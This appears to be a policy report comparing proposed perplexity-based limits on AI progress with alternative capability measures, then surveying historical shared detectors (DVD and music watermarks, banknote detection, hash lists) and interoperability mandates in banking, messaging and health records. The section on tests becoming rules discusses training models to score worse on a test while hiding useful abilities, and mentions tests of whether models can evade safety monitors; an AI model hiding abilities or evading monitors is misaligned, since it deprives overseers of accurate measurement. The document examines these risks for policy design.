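Model A has better perplexity than model B, even though B predicts the text better. A's tokens are shorter on average, so it makes more predictions and each one is easier. Bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing the total loss by the text's length in bytes, which is the same for both models.

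Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on perplexity per token would make Anthropic's models seem closer to the limit. OpenAI employees replied that they hadn't proposed a specific rule and that adjusting for the difference would be easy. The table supports the second point, as long as everyone tests on the same text. Without the adjustment, a company could get further below a limit in real terms just by switching to longer tokens.

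The same issue may affect OpenAI's own series. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produced fewer tokens, the uncorrected figures would understate the improvement.

Companies would also need to test their models on the same text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's measurements of 13 models on held-out data from its own codebase. It finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI acknowledges that the dataset is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Rivals can't repeat the test on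 OpenAI's private code, and a model trained on similar code would have an advantage. Under a limit, however, a good score would count against a company by bringing it closer to having to stop.

### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

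OpenAI's models show how much that can matter. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of the models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
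| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could lead companies to pretrain smaller models and use more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, and proposed combining it with other measurements. A perplexity limit could still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity gained capability about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the estimate also holds for closed models, a limit could at most roughly halve the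 pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, especially since a limit would give companies more reason to invest in other kinds of training.

Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the figures, including those for unreleased models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how a company divides its computing power and how well it oversees its AI agents.

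These measures would cover more of what matters, but they bring back the problems with ordinary tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index places models and benchmarks on a common scale using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In a simple version, the chance that a model gets a question right is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)),

where a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets the question right 50% of the time. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. Testers can estimate a model's ability from whichever benchmarks it has taken, but the score still depends on the prompts, tools and attempts allowed in each one. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* adds that the size of a unit comes from the modelling assumptions,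 so a rise from 130 to 140 needn't be the same improvement as one from 140 to 150.

### When a test becomes a rule

Companies have more reason to manipulate a test once a law or agreement depends on it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives as its simplest example a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, because it would give the letter a probability of zero. An auditor would spot this easily, but a subtler version might use training data that makes a model worse at predicting the test text while barely affecting its useful abilities. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating, for instance if a company has a legitimate reason to train its models to predict several tokens at once.

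Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect the training code and data, and try to bring out abilities companies have hidden. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods during a pause, then advance very quickly if the perplexity limit were lifted or someone stole the methods. They still support the limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, because they expect people to notice the worst manipulation and improve the rule.

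A required test can also go out of date quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that leading models scored below 1% when the test launched in March 2026. Eight months later, a perfect score on the adapted setup left no room to measure further progress there. A law that named such a test could be obsolete before it took effect. Replacing the questions solves that problem, but the new scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless the testers also run some older models on the new version.

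Whoever chooses the test can favour themselves, which is a form of standards capture. OpenAI proposed a measure that it already tracks, and Anthropic answered with its own version of a capability index. Some members of MLCommons have models that are graded by its AILuminate benchmark. None of this proves that the measures are biased, but an independent body could choose the test text and keep it secret. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared dataset fairly easily.

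Regulators could instead let companies choose some of their tests but require them to report the prompts, tools, attempts, computing budget and grader in a common format. They could also require one run on a standard setup and one on the best setup the company has found. For ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI would then have to report both 70.3% and 100%. The standard setup makes models easier to compare, and the best setup better shows what a skilled user could get a model to do. For dangerous abilities, such as writing cyberattacks, the higher score matters more, because an attacker can adapt the setup too. Companies also have the most reason to keep that score low, so an outside tester should try to beat it.

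## Earlier shared detectors: DVD and music watermarks, banknotes and image hash lists

Rival companies tried to agree on shared detectors long before generative AI. In the 1990s, film studios wanted every DVD recorder to recognise one watermark, and record companies wanted something similar in music players. Central banks wanted image software and printers to recognise banknotes. Later, internet companies began sharing lists for recognising known images of child abuse and terrorism. The film and music watermarks failed, while the banknote system and the image lists are still in use.

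| | Who wanted detection | Who paid, or would have paid | Who owned the technology | Who controlled the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD watermark | Film studios | Makers of players, recorders and computers | Seven companies in a merged group | A board from three industries |
| Music watermark | Record companies | Makers of music players | Competing bidders | A consortium led by the recording industry |
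| Banknote detection | Central banks | Central banks | Digimarc | Central banks |
| Image hash lists | Platforms, victims and police | Platforms and, in part, governments | Microsoft, for PhotoDNA | The organisation that keeps each list |

### The DVD watermark

DVD players went on sale in late 1996. A digital copy of a film is as good as the original, so the studios feared that people would copy films once they could buy DVD recorders. That year, the film, consumer-electronics and computer industries set up the Copy Protection Technical Working Group. Bloom, Cox and colleagues, engineers from companies that included direct competitors, describe the group's work from the inside in *Copy Protection for DVD Video* (1999). Anyone could join the group, but it had no power to make official decisions. Its motto was "keeping honest people honest", and it wanted a cheap system to stop casual copying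 rather than determined hackers.

The studios already scrambled their discs with the Content Scramble System (CSS), and a company needed a licence to make players that could unscramble them. A film could also carry a two-bit label with the rules for copying it. But anyone could strip the label from the file, and it disappeared when a player converted the film to an analogue signal. A watermark in the picture would survive the conversion. Recorders that detected the watermark would not copy the film, and players would not play illegal copies.

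In July 1997, a subgroup invited proposals, and 11 companies responded. Five of them, Hitachi, IBM, NEC, Pioneer and Sony, later combined their methods as the Galaxy group, according to Hitachi's *Digital Video Watermarking Technologies United* (1999). The one remaining rival proposal came from Philips, Macrovision and Digimarc, which called themselves the Millennium group. Hitachi expected a decision by the summer of 1999.

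The need for a cheap detector limited what the watermark could do. Drive makers wanted the detector to fit in the unused space on their existing chips, about 30,000 logic gates. The detector therefore couldn't store a frame of video and compare it with the next one. It also had to find the mark after someone resized the picture, which meant searching at many sizes. Each extra size gives unmarked video another chance to match, so false positives rise, just as they do when an editor runs 20 AI detectors on one photograph.

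A false positive would also have done more harm than in a newsroom, because the machine would have acted on it automatically. In an example from Bloom and colleagues, nobody could record the Super Bowl on DVD if any part of the broadcast set off the detector. Suppose a detector wrongly found a mark in one frame in a million. A four-hour broadcast at 30 frames a second has 432,000 frames, so if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 35%.

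The DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), which licensed CSS and had members from all three industries, took over the choice of watermark. It suspended its evaluation in January 2000, although both groups' watermarks had passed its tests, according to Widescreen Review's *Galaxy And Millennium Groups Agree To Combine Efforts* (2001). After more than a year of negotiations, the groups merged in April 2001. IBM was not among the seven members of the merged group. Macrovision became the only company that could license the combined technology.

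The merger left one leading candidate, but device makers still had to agree to pay for a detector. According to *Content Protection Status Report II* (2002) from the MPAA, the film studios' trade association, the DVD CCA board moved its deadline from 30 April to 1 August 2002 to allow more study. DVD CCA then announced that the board's term had ended without a choice. It invited new proposals in October 2005, but its later announcements, up to February 2009, don't mention choosing one.

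The industries disagreed about what had gone wrong, and a gag order on the board made it hard for outsiders to find out. CDRinfo's *Industry blamed for missing content-protection deadline*, which reproduces an EE Times report, quotes an executive at the studios' association blaming the computer industry for withdrawing its support at the last moment. People in the computer and electronics industries replied that none of the proposals had proved viable in months of testing. Marlin Blizinsky, a Microsoft lawyer on the board, confirmed voting no because of the cost and the effect on the machines. One proposal that didn't reach the final round would have left Microsoft's Xbox unable to play DVDs.

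Both sides had an interest in blaming someone else. But Blizinsky's explanation and the earlier test results suggest that cost mattered at least as much as whether the detectors worked. The studios would have received most of the benefit, while computer makers would have paid for a circuit that only restricted their customers. Hitachi, Pioneer and Sony could hope to offset the cost of their detectors with licence fees from the watermark, but Microsoft couldn't. The companies that would have paid also had votes on the board.

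The DVD companies failed to agree on one watermarking technology in five years, but AI companies that sign the EU's transparency code don't have to, because it lets them keep their own watermarks. Each signatory also pays mainly to detect its own output. California's rules for platforms are closer to the DVD case, because they put the cost of detection on companies that didn't make the content. But the platforms must by law read records of origin and can't vote that duty down. The studios were also eager to mark their films, whereas many AI providers mark their output only because the law requires it.

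The DVD watermark would also have left a gap like the one left by open-weight models. Players without a CSS licence wouldn't have checked for the mark, so someone could have kept one player for legal discs and another for copies. The licence could forbid companies from combining the two in one machine, but Bloom and colleagues admitted that nobody could enforce that ban on a personal computer.

### The Secure Digital Music Initiative

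The recording industry tried something similar with the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of about 200 companies from the music, electronics and computer industries. SDMI planned to hide an inaudible watermark in songs. Players and recorders would check for it and might then block copying, according to a statement by the researcher Scott Craver and colleagues. SDMI had less power over device makers than the film studios did, because ordinary music CDs weren't scrambled. A company could build a player that ignored the watermark and still played everything its customers owned.

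In September 2000, SDMI invited the public to attack four proposed watermarks and two other security technologies. According to the invitation, which Farber (2000) passed on in *A public challenge*, the companies bidding to supply the technology had been asked to submit to the test. Participants had three weeks and could win $10,000. They could download samples of marked music, but Craver and Wu report in *Reading Between the Lines* that SDMI gave them no documentation and no direct access to the software that added or detected the marks.

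A team led by researchers at Princeton University announced that it had removed the watermarks without significantly reducing the sound quality, according to InternetNews' *Princeton Team Cracks SDMI*. In eWeek's *Sound Hack?*, Edward Felten, one of the team's leaders, called the contest partly a public-relations exercise and a poor test of whether the technologies would withstand pirates. Matt Oppenheim, a member of the contest committee, defended the contest as a legitimate security test. If anything, the rules made the watermarks look stronger than they were, because real pirates would have had years to work on them and could have taken a player apart.

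The researchers planned to present their methods at a conference in April 2001. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* describes a letter in which Oppenheim, on behalf of SDMI, warned them that publication could expose them to action under American copyright law. They withdrew the paper. SDMI then said it had never intended to sue, and the computing association USENIX later published the paper. SDMI suspended its work in May 2001 without agreeing on any of the technologies.

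Music watermarks were harder to protect than AI watermarks because the detector had to be built into millions of players. Owners had good reasons to disable it, and manufacturers couldn't easily update it. An AI company can avoid these problems by keeping its detector on its own servers, but SDMI's experience supports Srinivasan's warning that hiding the detector may not be enough.

Music watermarks also had to withstand the best attackers, because once one person had removed the mark from a popular song, everyone else could copy that version. Removing the mark from an AI-generated picture hides the origin of only that picture, unless the attacker publishes a tool that others can use.

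### Banknote detection in image software

The central banks' project began in the early 1990s, when the G10 countries set up a study group on colour copiers and scanners, according to Currency News. By 1998 the group was paying Digimarc, one of the companies behind the Millennium watermark, to develop a mark that could be printed into a banknote's design. Scanners, image software and printers would detect the mark and block processing of the note.

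According to draft minutes that the Bank for International Settlements (1998) sent to the members, the central banks agreed in Stockholm that June to share costs based on each country's GDP and to weight their votes in a similar way. Members would contribute even to projects that did not benefit them directly. They set aside $1.5 million for the next stage of Digimarc's research, subject to later approval. They worried about hackers, how quickly manufacturers would adopt the software, and an open-ended commitment to pay royalties.

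They also worried about depending on Digimarc. The central banks had agreed that the new euro notes should have no feature that only one company could supply. But Digimarc had adapted its existing technology, so it was hard to tell which parts would belong to the banks.

Under Digimarc's *Counterfeit Deterrence System Development and License Agreement*, a heavily redacted contract from 1999, Digimarc kept ownership of what it developed, and the customer covered Digimarc's costs. Digimarc also had to deposit the source code and technical documents with an independent agent. The customer could use this material in certain circumstances, for example if it ended the contract and Digimarc couldn't show that it was able to continue. Companies that rely on Google's SynthID could ask for a similar arrangement, so that they could still read their old marks if Google withdrew.

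Adobe included the banknote detection system in Photoshop CS in October 2003, and GCN (2004) reports that other imaging programs and many digital colour copiers already had it. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which ran the system, gave manufacturers the code for free and asked Adobe not to publicise it. In January 2004, a Photoshop user complained in an online forum that the program behaved strangely when opening a picture of a $20 bill. MacTech's *Photoshop CS uses anti counterfeiting technology* (2004) reports that Adobe then acknowledged the detector and Digimarc confirmed that it had written the code.

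Adobe had sent its public explanation of the detector to the central banks for approval. Foster (2004), of the US Federal Reserve, told colleagues in an email that the text needed only minor edits. In the explanation, Adobe's product manager argued that the detector did not noticeably slow Photoshop down and that users could lose money if someone paid them with a forged note.

Those arguments partly explain why Adobe accepted code it hadn't written. The code cost nothing, affected few customers and came from institutions with no interest in competing with Adobe. Companies may also have wanted to avoid a legal requirement. CBS News' *Secret Software Angers Customers* mentions a formal proposal in the EU to make all software companies include such technology. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the central banks' group CBCDG, describes adoption as voluntary but says some countries are considering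 legislation, procurement preferences and import restrictions.

Many customers were angry, mainly because they feared that Adobe would block other kinds of images next. Gene Spafford, a security expert at Purdue University, said Adobe should have told its customers, and he wondered how closely Adobe had been able to examine the code. Network World's *No can scan* found no sign that Adobe had inspected the source code. Another expert, Bruce Schneier, called the system a great one that stopped casual counterfeiters without affecting privacy. CBCDG says independent tests have since confirmed that the system doesn't affect privacy.

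There is no good public measure of how much counterfeiting the system has prevented. CBCDG says that levels of counterfeit currency remain low, but notes also have other security features, such as ones people can check by eye. A better test would compare forgeries of marked and unmarked notes in the same country. The central banks may have the data for this, since early tests found that Photoshop recognised only some notes, including the new $20 bill. They seem to consider the system worth keeping. Digimarc (2022) announced an extension of its agreement with CBCDG to the end of 2029, and CBCDG says it now has 36 members.

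A counterfeiter could avoid the detector by using a program that didn't include it. Microsoft, for example, said in 2004 that Windows did not include it. This gap matters less for banknotes than for AI-generated content, because a forged note still has to pass inspection by shopkeepers, banks and machines, while a false AI-generated picture can do harm as soon as people see it online.

Central banks also found it easier to cooperate than AI companies do. They don't compete for customers, and each wants other people's machines to recognise its notes. Digimarc doesn't compete with the central banks, whereas Google sells AI services that compete with those of the companies using its watermark. The banknote detector only has to block a copy, so the user doesn't need to know how it works. But an editor who accuses someone of passing off an AI-generated picture as a photograph needs evidence that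 others can check.

The central banks' way of sharing costs would be easier to copy. A consortium of AI providers could charge each member according to its revenue or the amount of content it generates, which would keep fees low for small firms. But if it also gave larger contributors more votes, as the central banks did, the biggest companies could shape the shared detector to suit themselves.

### Shared lists of known images

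Online platforms use a different method to recognise images already identified as illegal or harmful. In 2009, Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA, which reduces a picture to a short series of numbers based on its patterns of light and dark. People call this a hash too, but unlike the hashes in signed metadata, it changes only slightly when someone resizes or compresses the picture.

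The process has four steps:

- an analyst identifies an illegal picture and adds its hash to a list;
- a platform calculates the hash of each picture that its users upload;
- software measures how far this hash is from those on the list;
- if the distance is below a set threshold, the platform blocks the picture or sends it to a person for review.

The platform needs only the hashes, so it never has to store the illegal pictures. Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA free to organisations that qualify, so its patents haven't caused a royalty dispute like the one over the DVD watermark.

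The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, keeps one of the main lists of hashes of child-abuse images for its member companies. People grade every item, and a separate team checks their work. According to IWF's *All-time hash data*, its analysts assessed 514,831 images and videos in 2025. The hashes also go into a British police database.

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, and other companies can apply to join. In 2022, GIFCT counted about 370,000 distinct items in its shared database, made up of 280,000 images, 90,000 videos and 200 texts. By 2024 the total had reached 408,000 (GIFCT, 2025). Members can also coordinate their response when an attack has a significant online element, such as a video by the attacker. They did so seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact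 in 2025* (2026). These figures show that companies use the system, but they don't measure how much harmful material it stops.

Companies have less reason to free-ride with image hash lists than with watermarks. Adding a hash takes little work once a company has found an image, and in return it can use what everyone else has found. Small platforms gain the most, because they can't afford large teams of analysts. Unlike a visible AI label, the lists are unlikely to drive away customers that a platform wants to keep.

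Hash lists also have an interoperability problem, because hashes made with different methods can't be compared. In 2022, GIFCT had 2.1 million hashes for 370,000 items, almost six per item. In its *Annual transparency report 2025*, the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual exploitation, includes a project to make video hashes interoperable.

One kind of error can occur when an innocent picture happens to have a hash close to one on the list. Suppose a network checks a billion pictures a day and one innocent picture in ten million matches by mistake. That makes about 100 false matches a day. If the network also correctly matches 900 pictures that day, a tenth of its matches are wrong.

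An analyst may also add a harmless item to the list. If this happened with one in 1,000 of GIFCT's 408,000 items, the list would contain 408 errors, and every platform that relied on it could repeat them. Errors in a company's own list affect only its own site. People whose posts are removed can't inspect the list, and GIFCT's headline totals don't include a count of mistaken matches.

Outsiders can't easily check the lists either. In most countries they can't legally view the child-abuse images behind the hashes, though there is broad agreement about what belongs on that list. There is less agreement about terrorist content, because a video of an attack may be propaganda in one post and a journalist's evidence in another, and both copies have the same hash. GIFCT's *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts* reports that a group of investigators from GIFCT's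 member companies recognised this risk when it proposed sharing more information, and wanted guardrails and consultation with human-rights organisations.

A hash list matches only pictures that someone has already found, so people can defeat it by editing a picture heavily enough or by making a new one. This is the main reason the method doesn't transfer well to AI-generated content. A watermark detector, by contrast, can detect a picture that nobody has seen before.

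An AI company could get around this by recording a hash of everything it generates, which would be a version of the logs that Puccetti rated as having limited interoperability. Such a list would be enormous, since Google has counted more than 180 billion images and videos with SynthID marks, about 440,000 times as many items as GIFCT has. Each genuine photograph would have that many more chances of a false match, so the threshold for a match would have to be much stricter, and more edited copies would be missed.

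A shared list would work better for fakes that someone has already exposed. If a news agency proved that the picture of the flooded airport was AI-generated, it could add the hash to a list shared with other newsrooms. Their software would then recognise resized copies and screenshots, even if the picture had never carried a watermark. The newsrooms would first have to agree on who could add pictures and how a photographer could get a genuine one removed.

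## Earlier interoperability mandates: bank accounts, messaging and health records

Governments have ordered competitors in banking, messaging and health care to connect their systems, whereas the central banks and internet companies in the previous section mostly cooperated by choice. The transparency code lets signatories choose among four ways to connect their detectors. Banking is a useful comparison because Britain imposed one interface on its largest banks, while the EU left the choice open.

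### Open banking in Britain and the EU

Open banking lets customers share their bank data with other companies. A budgeting app can show accounts from several banks on one screen, and a shop can take a payment straight from a customer's account without a card. In both cases, the company's software sends requests, known as API calls, to the bank's software. Before the law required access, banks often blocked these companies.

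The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) gave licensed companies free access to an account whenever its owner agreed. It came into force in 2016, and member states had until 2018 to put it into national law, according to CEPS (2023), a Brussels research institute. Britain, then still a member, adopted the same rules. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had found too little competition in retail banking, so it also ordered the nine largest banks to fund a body, now called Open Banking Limited, and to use the single interface that this body designed.

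The EU chose not to impose one interface because this might "counter the objective of promoting competition and innovation" (European Commission, *Impact Assessment Report*, 2023). Banks that built a dedicated interface had to let companies in through the customer website when the interface failed, unless their national regulator exempted them.

| | Britain's nine largest banks | EU |
|---|---|---|
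| Start | January 2018, with four of the nine ready on time | September 2019 for the technical rules |
| Failed calls | 0.48% in September 2026 | No central data in 2023 |
| Reported cost | Over £150 million by October 2021 | Over €2 billion in one-off costs |

In September 2026, companies made about 2.92 billion successful API calls to the British banks, and about 14 million calls failed, according to Open Banking Limited's *API Performance Stats*. The interfaces were available 99.51% of the time if each bank is judged by its worst-performing function, or 99.79% if functions are weighted by use. The banks supply the data themselves, but Open Banking Limited publishes results for each of 19 brands. Anyone can see, for example, that most functions at the private bank Coutts were unavailable for 3.3% of the month, or about 24 hours.

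Use of open banking payments has grown quickly from a low base. Joachim, a data scientist at Open Banking Limited, reports 351 million payments in 2025, up 57% on the year before. That is still less than 1% of the roughly 48 billion payments people and businesses in Britain make each year. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *UK Open Banking passes billion payments & 100bn API calls* that the total since launch had passed one billion by July 2026.

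The number of people using open banking is harder to establish. Open Banking Limited counted 18.81 million user connections in June 2026, but someone who connects accounts at two bank brands counts twice. September's calls average about 155 per connection, so many probably come from apps that refresh balances automatically.

The EU has no comparable figures. In 2023, the European Commission could cite only a private estimate of almost 19 million users in 2021 across all of Europe, including countries outside the EU. It reported that too many operations failed but had no figure for the failure rate. Interfaces varied in quality, and some companies kept using the banks' customer websites even when a dedicated interface existed. In the Commission's consultation, 45% of respondents thought the EU's open banking rules had not succeeded and 29% thought they had, although 65% agreed that PSD2 had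 helped make data sharing safe.

The banks' interfaces differed so much that companies called API aggregators appeared. They build connections to many banks and sell access to them, which adds a cost and puts another company between the bank and the app. An aggregator could similarly offer the newspaper editor one page that queries 20 AI detectors with different interfaces, but somebody would have to pay for it.

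The editor would also need the detectors to be reliable. If each one failed to answer 0.48% of queries, like the British banks, and the failures were independent, the chance of getting all 20 answers would be

0.9952^20 ≈ 0.91.

With a failure rate of 5%, it would be only 0.36. The editor could retry after a short fault, but the checking program would have to report a missing answer as missing, not as "no mark found".

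Officials in both Britain and the EU underestimated the cost. The CMA had expected about £20 million, less than a seventh of what the project had cost by October 2021. The EU had assumed in 2013 that giving other companies access would add only limited costs. The two totals in the table aren't directly comparable. The British figure probably leaves out much of the banks' own engineering work, while the EU figure covers thousands of banks and comes from an industry that objected to giving access for free.

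Britain had other advantages besides the single interface. The CMA dealt with nine banks, while the EU had to coordinate national authorities that imposed few penalties and disagreed even about which accounts the law covered. The Commission also mentions possible cultural differences. But Britain and the EU gave companies the same basic right of access, and companies active in both markets told the Commission that the British system had been easier to implement. The common standard and the body behind it therefore probably explain at least part of the difference.

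The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2023)365* (2023) proposed dropping the permanent second route into each bank, provided the dedicated interfaces were good enough. In Britain, the problem is that the CMA's order created a body to carry out a project, and open banking now needs a permanent body. Open Banking Limited announced in September 2026 that a steering group designing its successor had appointed an independent chair.

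### Messaging under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law for the largest technology platforms, puts the whole duty to connect on the dominant company and lets rivals choose whether to ask for a connection. Under Article 7, a designated messaging service must connect free of charge with any eligible rival that asks. The duty currently applies only to Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger. The Commission left out Apple's iMessage because it accepted that iMessage was not an important way for businesses to reach customers.

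The European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability* sets out Meta's timetable. Meta had to make one-to-one messages and file sharing interoperable on WhatsApp by March 2024 and on Messenger by September 2024. Group chats had to follow by September 2025, and voice and video calls are due by September 2027. Meta must also publish its technical terms and meet any reasonable request for interoperability within three months.

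WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. The DMA requires Meta to preserve this level of security. Meta (2026) therefore requires partners to use the Signal Protocol, a widely used encryption method, or an equally secure alternative.

A partner's app can connect directly to WhatsApp's server or go through a server the partner runs. Meta prefers direct connections because they make spam and abusive accounts easier to spot, while going through the partner's server gives the partner more control. In both cases, messages stay encrypted until they reach the recipient's device, but Meta can't control what the partner's app does with them after that.

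No service connected to WhatsApp for 20 months after the first deadline. In November 2025, two new apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, became the first partners, according to Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025). Bourreau and Krämer found in *Horizontal Interoperability of Social Networking Services* (2026) that both apps still had only waiting lists in December. By March 2026, Meta described BirdyChat as fully launched and Haiket as in advanced testing.

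WhatsApp users could not join group chats with users of another app until December 2026, 15 months after the deadline (Stan, 2026, *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app*). These chats work only with BirdyChat, since renamed Balsio. Meta says its own side was ready on time, so it could meet the deadline even though no user could yet join such a group.

There appears to be no public count of the link's users. WhatsApp users first have to turn on third-party chats, which is a particular obstacle for groups. Suppose a Balsio user wants to start a group with nine friends on WhatsApp. Even if 80% of WhatsApp users had turned the feature on, and each friend had decided independently, the chance that all nine had done so would be 0.8^9, or about 13%. Friends probably influence each other, which would raise the figure, but 80% is a very optimistic assumption for an optional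 setting.

Large rivals have several possible reasons not to connect with WhatsApp. Signal and Threema, which compete with it on privacy, have said that connecting would weaken the protection they give their users. Missing features may also deter rivals. BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, complained in March 2025 that Meta's offer left out editing and deleting messages and made it hard to find users on the other service. Bourreau and Krämer add that people can easily keep two messaging apps on one phone, so many don't need a link.

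A large rival may also lose potential users by connecting to WhatsApp, because fewer WhatsApp users would install its app if they could already reach everyone on it. A start-up with few users has much less to lose, which may explain why only start-ups have connected so far.

### American health records

The US government subsidised electronic health records before it dealt with the connections between systems. Under the HITECH Act of 2009, it eventually paid hospitals and doctors more than $35 billion for using electronic records. The share of hospitals with at least a basic system rose from 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015. But the early rules required little exchange of data. In the first stage, a hospital had to test once whether its system could send clinical information to another organisation, and a failed test counted.

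Many hospitals therefore bought systems that stored records well but were poor at sharing them, and replacing such a system is expensive. Some hospitals and software vendors also had business reasons not to share, since patients whose records move easily can switch to another hospital, and a vendor can charge for each connection to a competitor's system. In 2014, the federal office for health technology received about 60 unsolicited complaints about such "information blocking".

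For *Information Blocking* (2017), Adler-Milstein and Pfeifer surveyed 60 leaders of organisations that help hospitals and doctors exchange records. Half said that vendors routinely blocked exchange, and a quarter said the same of hospitals. Few people were in a better position to notice obstruction, though these leaders may have been quick to see it because their work depends on exchange.

Congress banned information blocking in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for vendors and exchange networks. The ban took effect only in April 2021, after the government wrote the detailed rules. In these rules, the government also adopted a standard, Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), which divides a record into units such as a medication or an allergy and defines how other software can request them. Vendors of certified systems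 had to pass tests and offer FHIR to their customers by the end of 2022.

In federal surveys, the share of hospitals that at least sometimes sent, received and looked up records electronically and added outside records to their own systems rose from 23% in 2014 to 70% in 2023. The share had already reached 41% in 2017, well before the ban and the FHIR deadline took effect, so these rules can't explain all the growth. Only 43% of hospitals did all four routinely in 2023.

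Enforcement came even later than the ban. The government could not fine vendors until September 2023, and it completed the rules for penalising hospitals and doctors in 2024. By September 2025, when the health department promised a crackdown, it had received more than 1,000 complaints but had not announced any fines.

The table compares the conditions under which each mandate operated.

| | British banks | EU banks | Messaging | US health records |
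|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common standard | One interface from the start | None required | Meta's interface | FHIR, 13 years after the HITECH Act |
| Body to run it | Funded by the nine banks | None for the whole EU | Meta | Federal office that certifies software |
| Testing | Monthly results for each brand | Varied by country | Meta approves partners | Tests before certification |
| Penalties | Mainly through the courts | Few | Up to 10% of Meta's worldwide turnover | Up to $1 million per violation |
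| Reason to connect | Apps want the data | Apps want the data | Weak for large rivals | Weak for some hospitals and vendors |

British open banking stood out because the nine banks had a clear standard to follow, and many other companies wanted the data and could complain when a connection failed. The banks had little to gain from cooperating, and large fines don't explain the difference, since for most of open banking's history the CMA could enforce its order only by going to court. Messaging has by far the largest possible fines, but because they apply only to Meta, they can't make Signal accept Meta's offer, even if they make Meta improve it.

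### Whether mandates freeze technology or entrench large firms

The most serious objection to these mandates is that they can strengthen the company they are meant to weaken. Bourreau and Krämer make this case about messaging and social networks, in a project supported by several regulators and by companies including Amazon, Apple and Google. They argue that a new app often grows because people install it alongside WhatsApp, and that WhatsApp becomes even more central if its users can reach the new app's users without installing it.

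The effect depends on how many people the link attracts to the new app in the first place. Suppose 100 people join it, each with ten different friends on WhatsApp. Without a link, 5% of those friends install the new app to keep in touch, so it ends up with 150 users. With a link, only 1% bother. The app is then better off only if the link attracts at least 137 people at the start, because

137 + 0.01 × 1,370 ≈ 151.

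If the link attracted 200 people, the app would have 220 users. If it attracted only 110, the app would have 121, fewer than without the link.

Nobody has measured which effect is larger for WhatsApp. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) counts the arrival of new messaging services as an early benefit of the law. The arrival of two small apps in more than two years is weak evidence of stronger competition, but it isn't evidence that the link has helped WhatsApp either. In April 2026 the Commission decided it was too early to extend the duty to social networks, citing technical complexity, limited demand and the short experience with messaging.

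Bourreau and Krämer also argue that regulators can't keep up with new features, since they have to decide whether the link must carry each one. The missing functions for editing and deleting messages support this. But the mandate hasn't stopped Meta from adding many features to WhatsApp and Messenger since the EU agreed on the law. The link has fallen behind these apps, which gives people another reason to use WhatsApp itself.

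A similar delay occurred with health records. The US government required version 4 of FHIR and kept that requirement when it updated its rules in December 2023, nine months after version 5 came out. This may have done little harm, because few vendors were in a hurry to switch and many hospitals had only just connected their systems using version 4.

Banking provides the best evidence that mandates don't freeze technology. Britain later added a function to its common interface that lets customers authorise a series of varying payments between their own accounts. In June 2026 this function accounted for 7.73 million payments, or 19% of the total, according to Open Banking Limited. Banks in the EU could design their own interfaces, and about half of those they offered by March 2022 covered areas where the law didn't require one, such as foreign exchange and investments. The European Commission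 notes that banks may charge for such extra services, which gives banks a reason to develop them.

Mandates can also favour large firms through the cost of compliance. American certification rules for health-record software apply to small vendors as well as large ones, and a small vendor has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost. The CMA's order bound only the nine largest banks, and Article 7 binds only Meta, so neither makes small competitors pay to open their systems.

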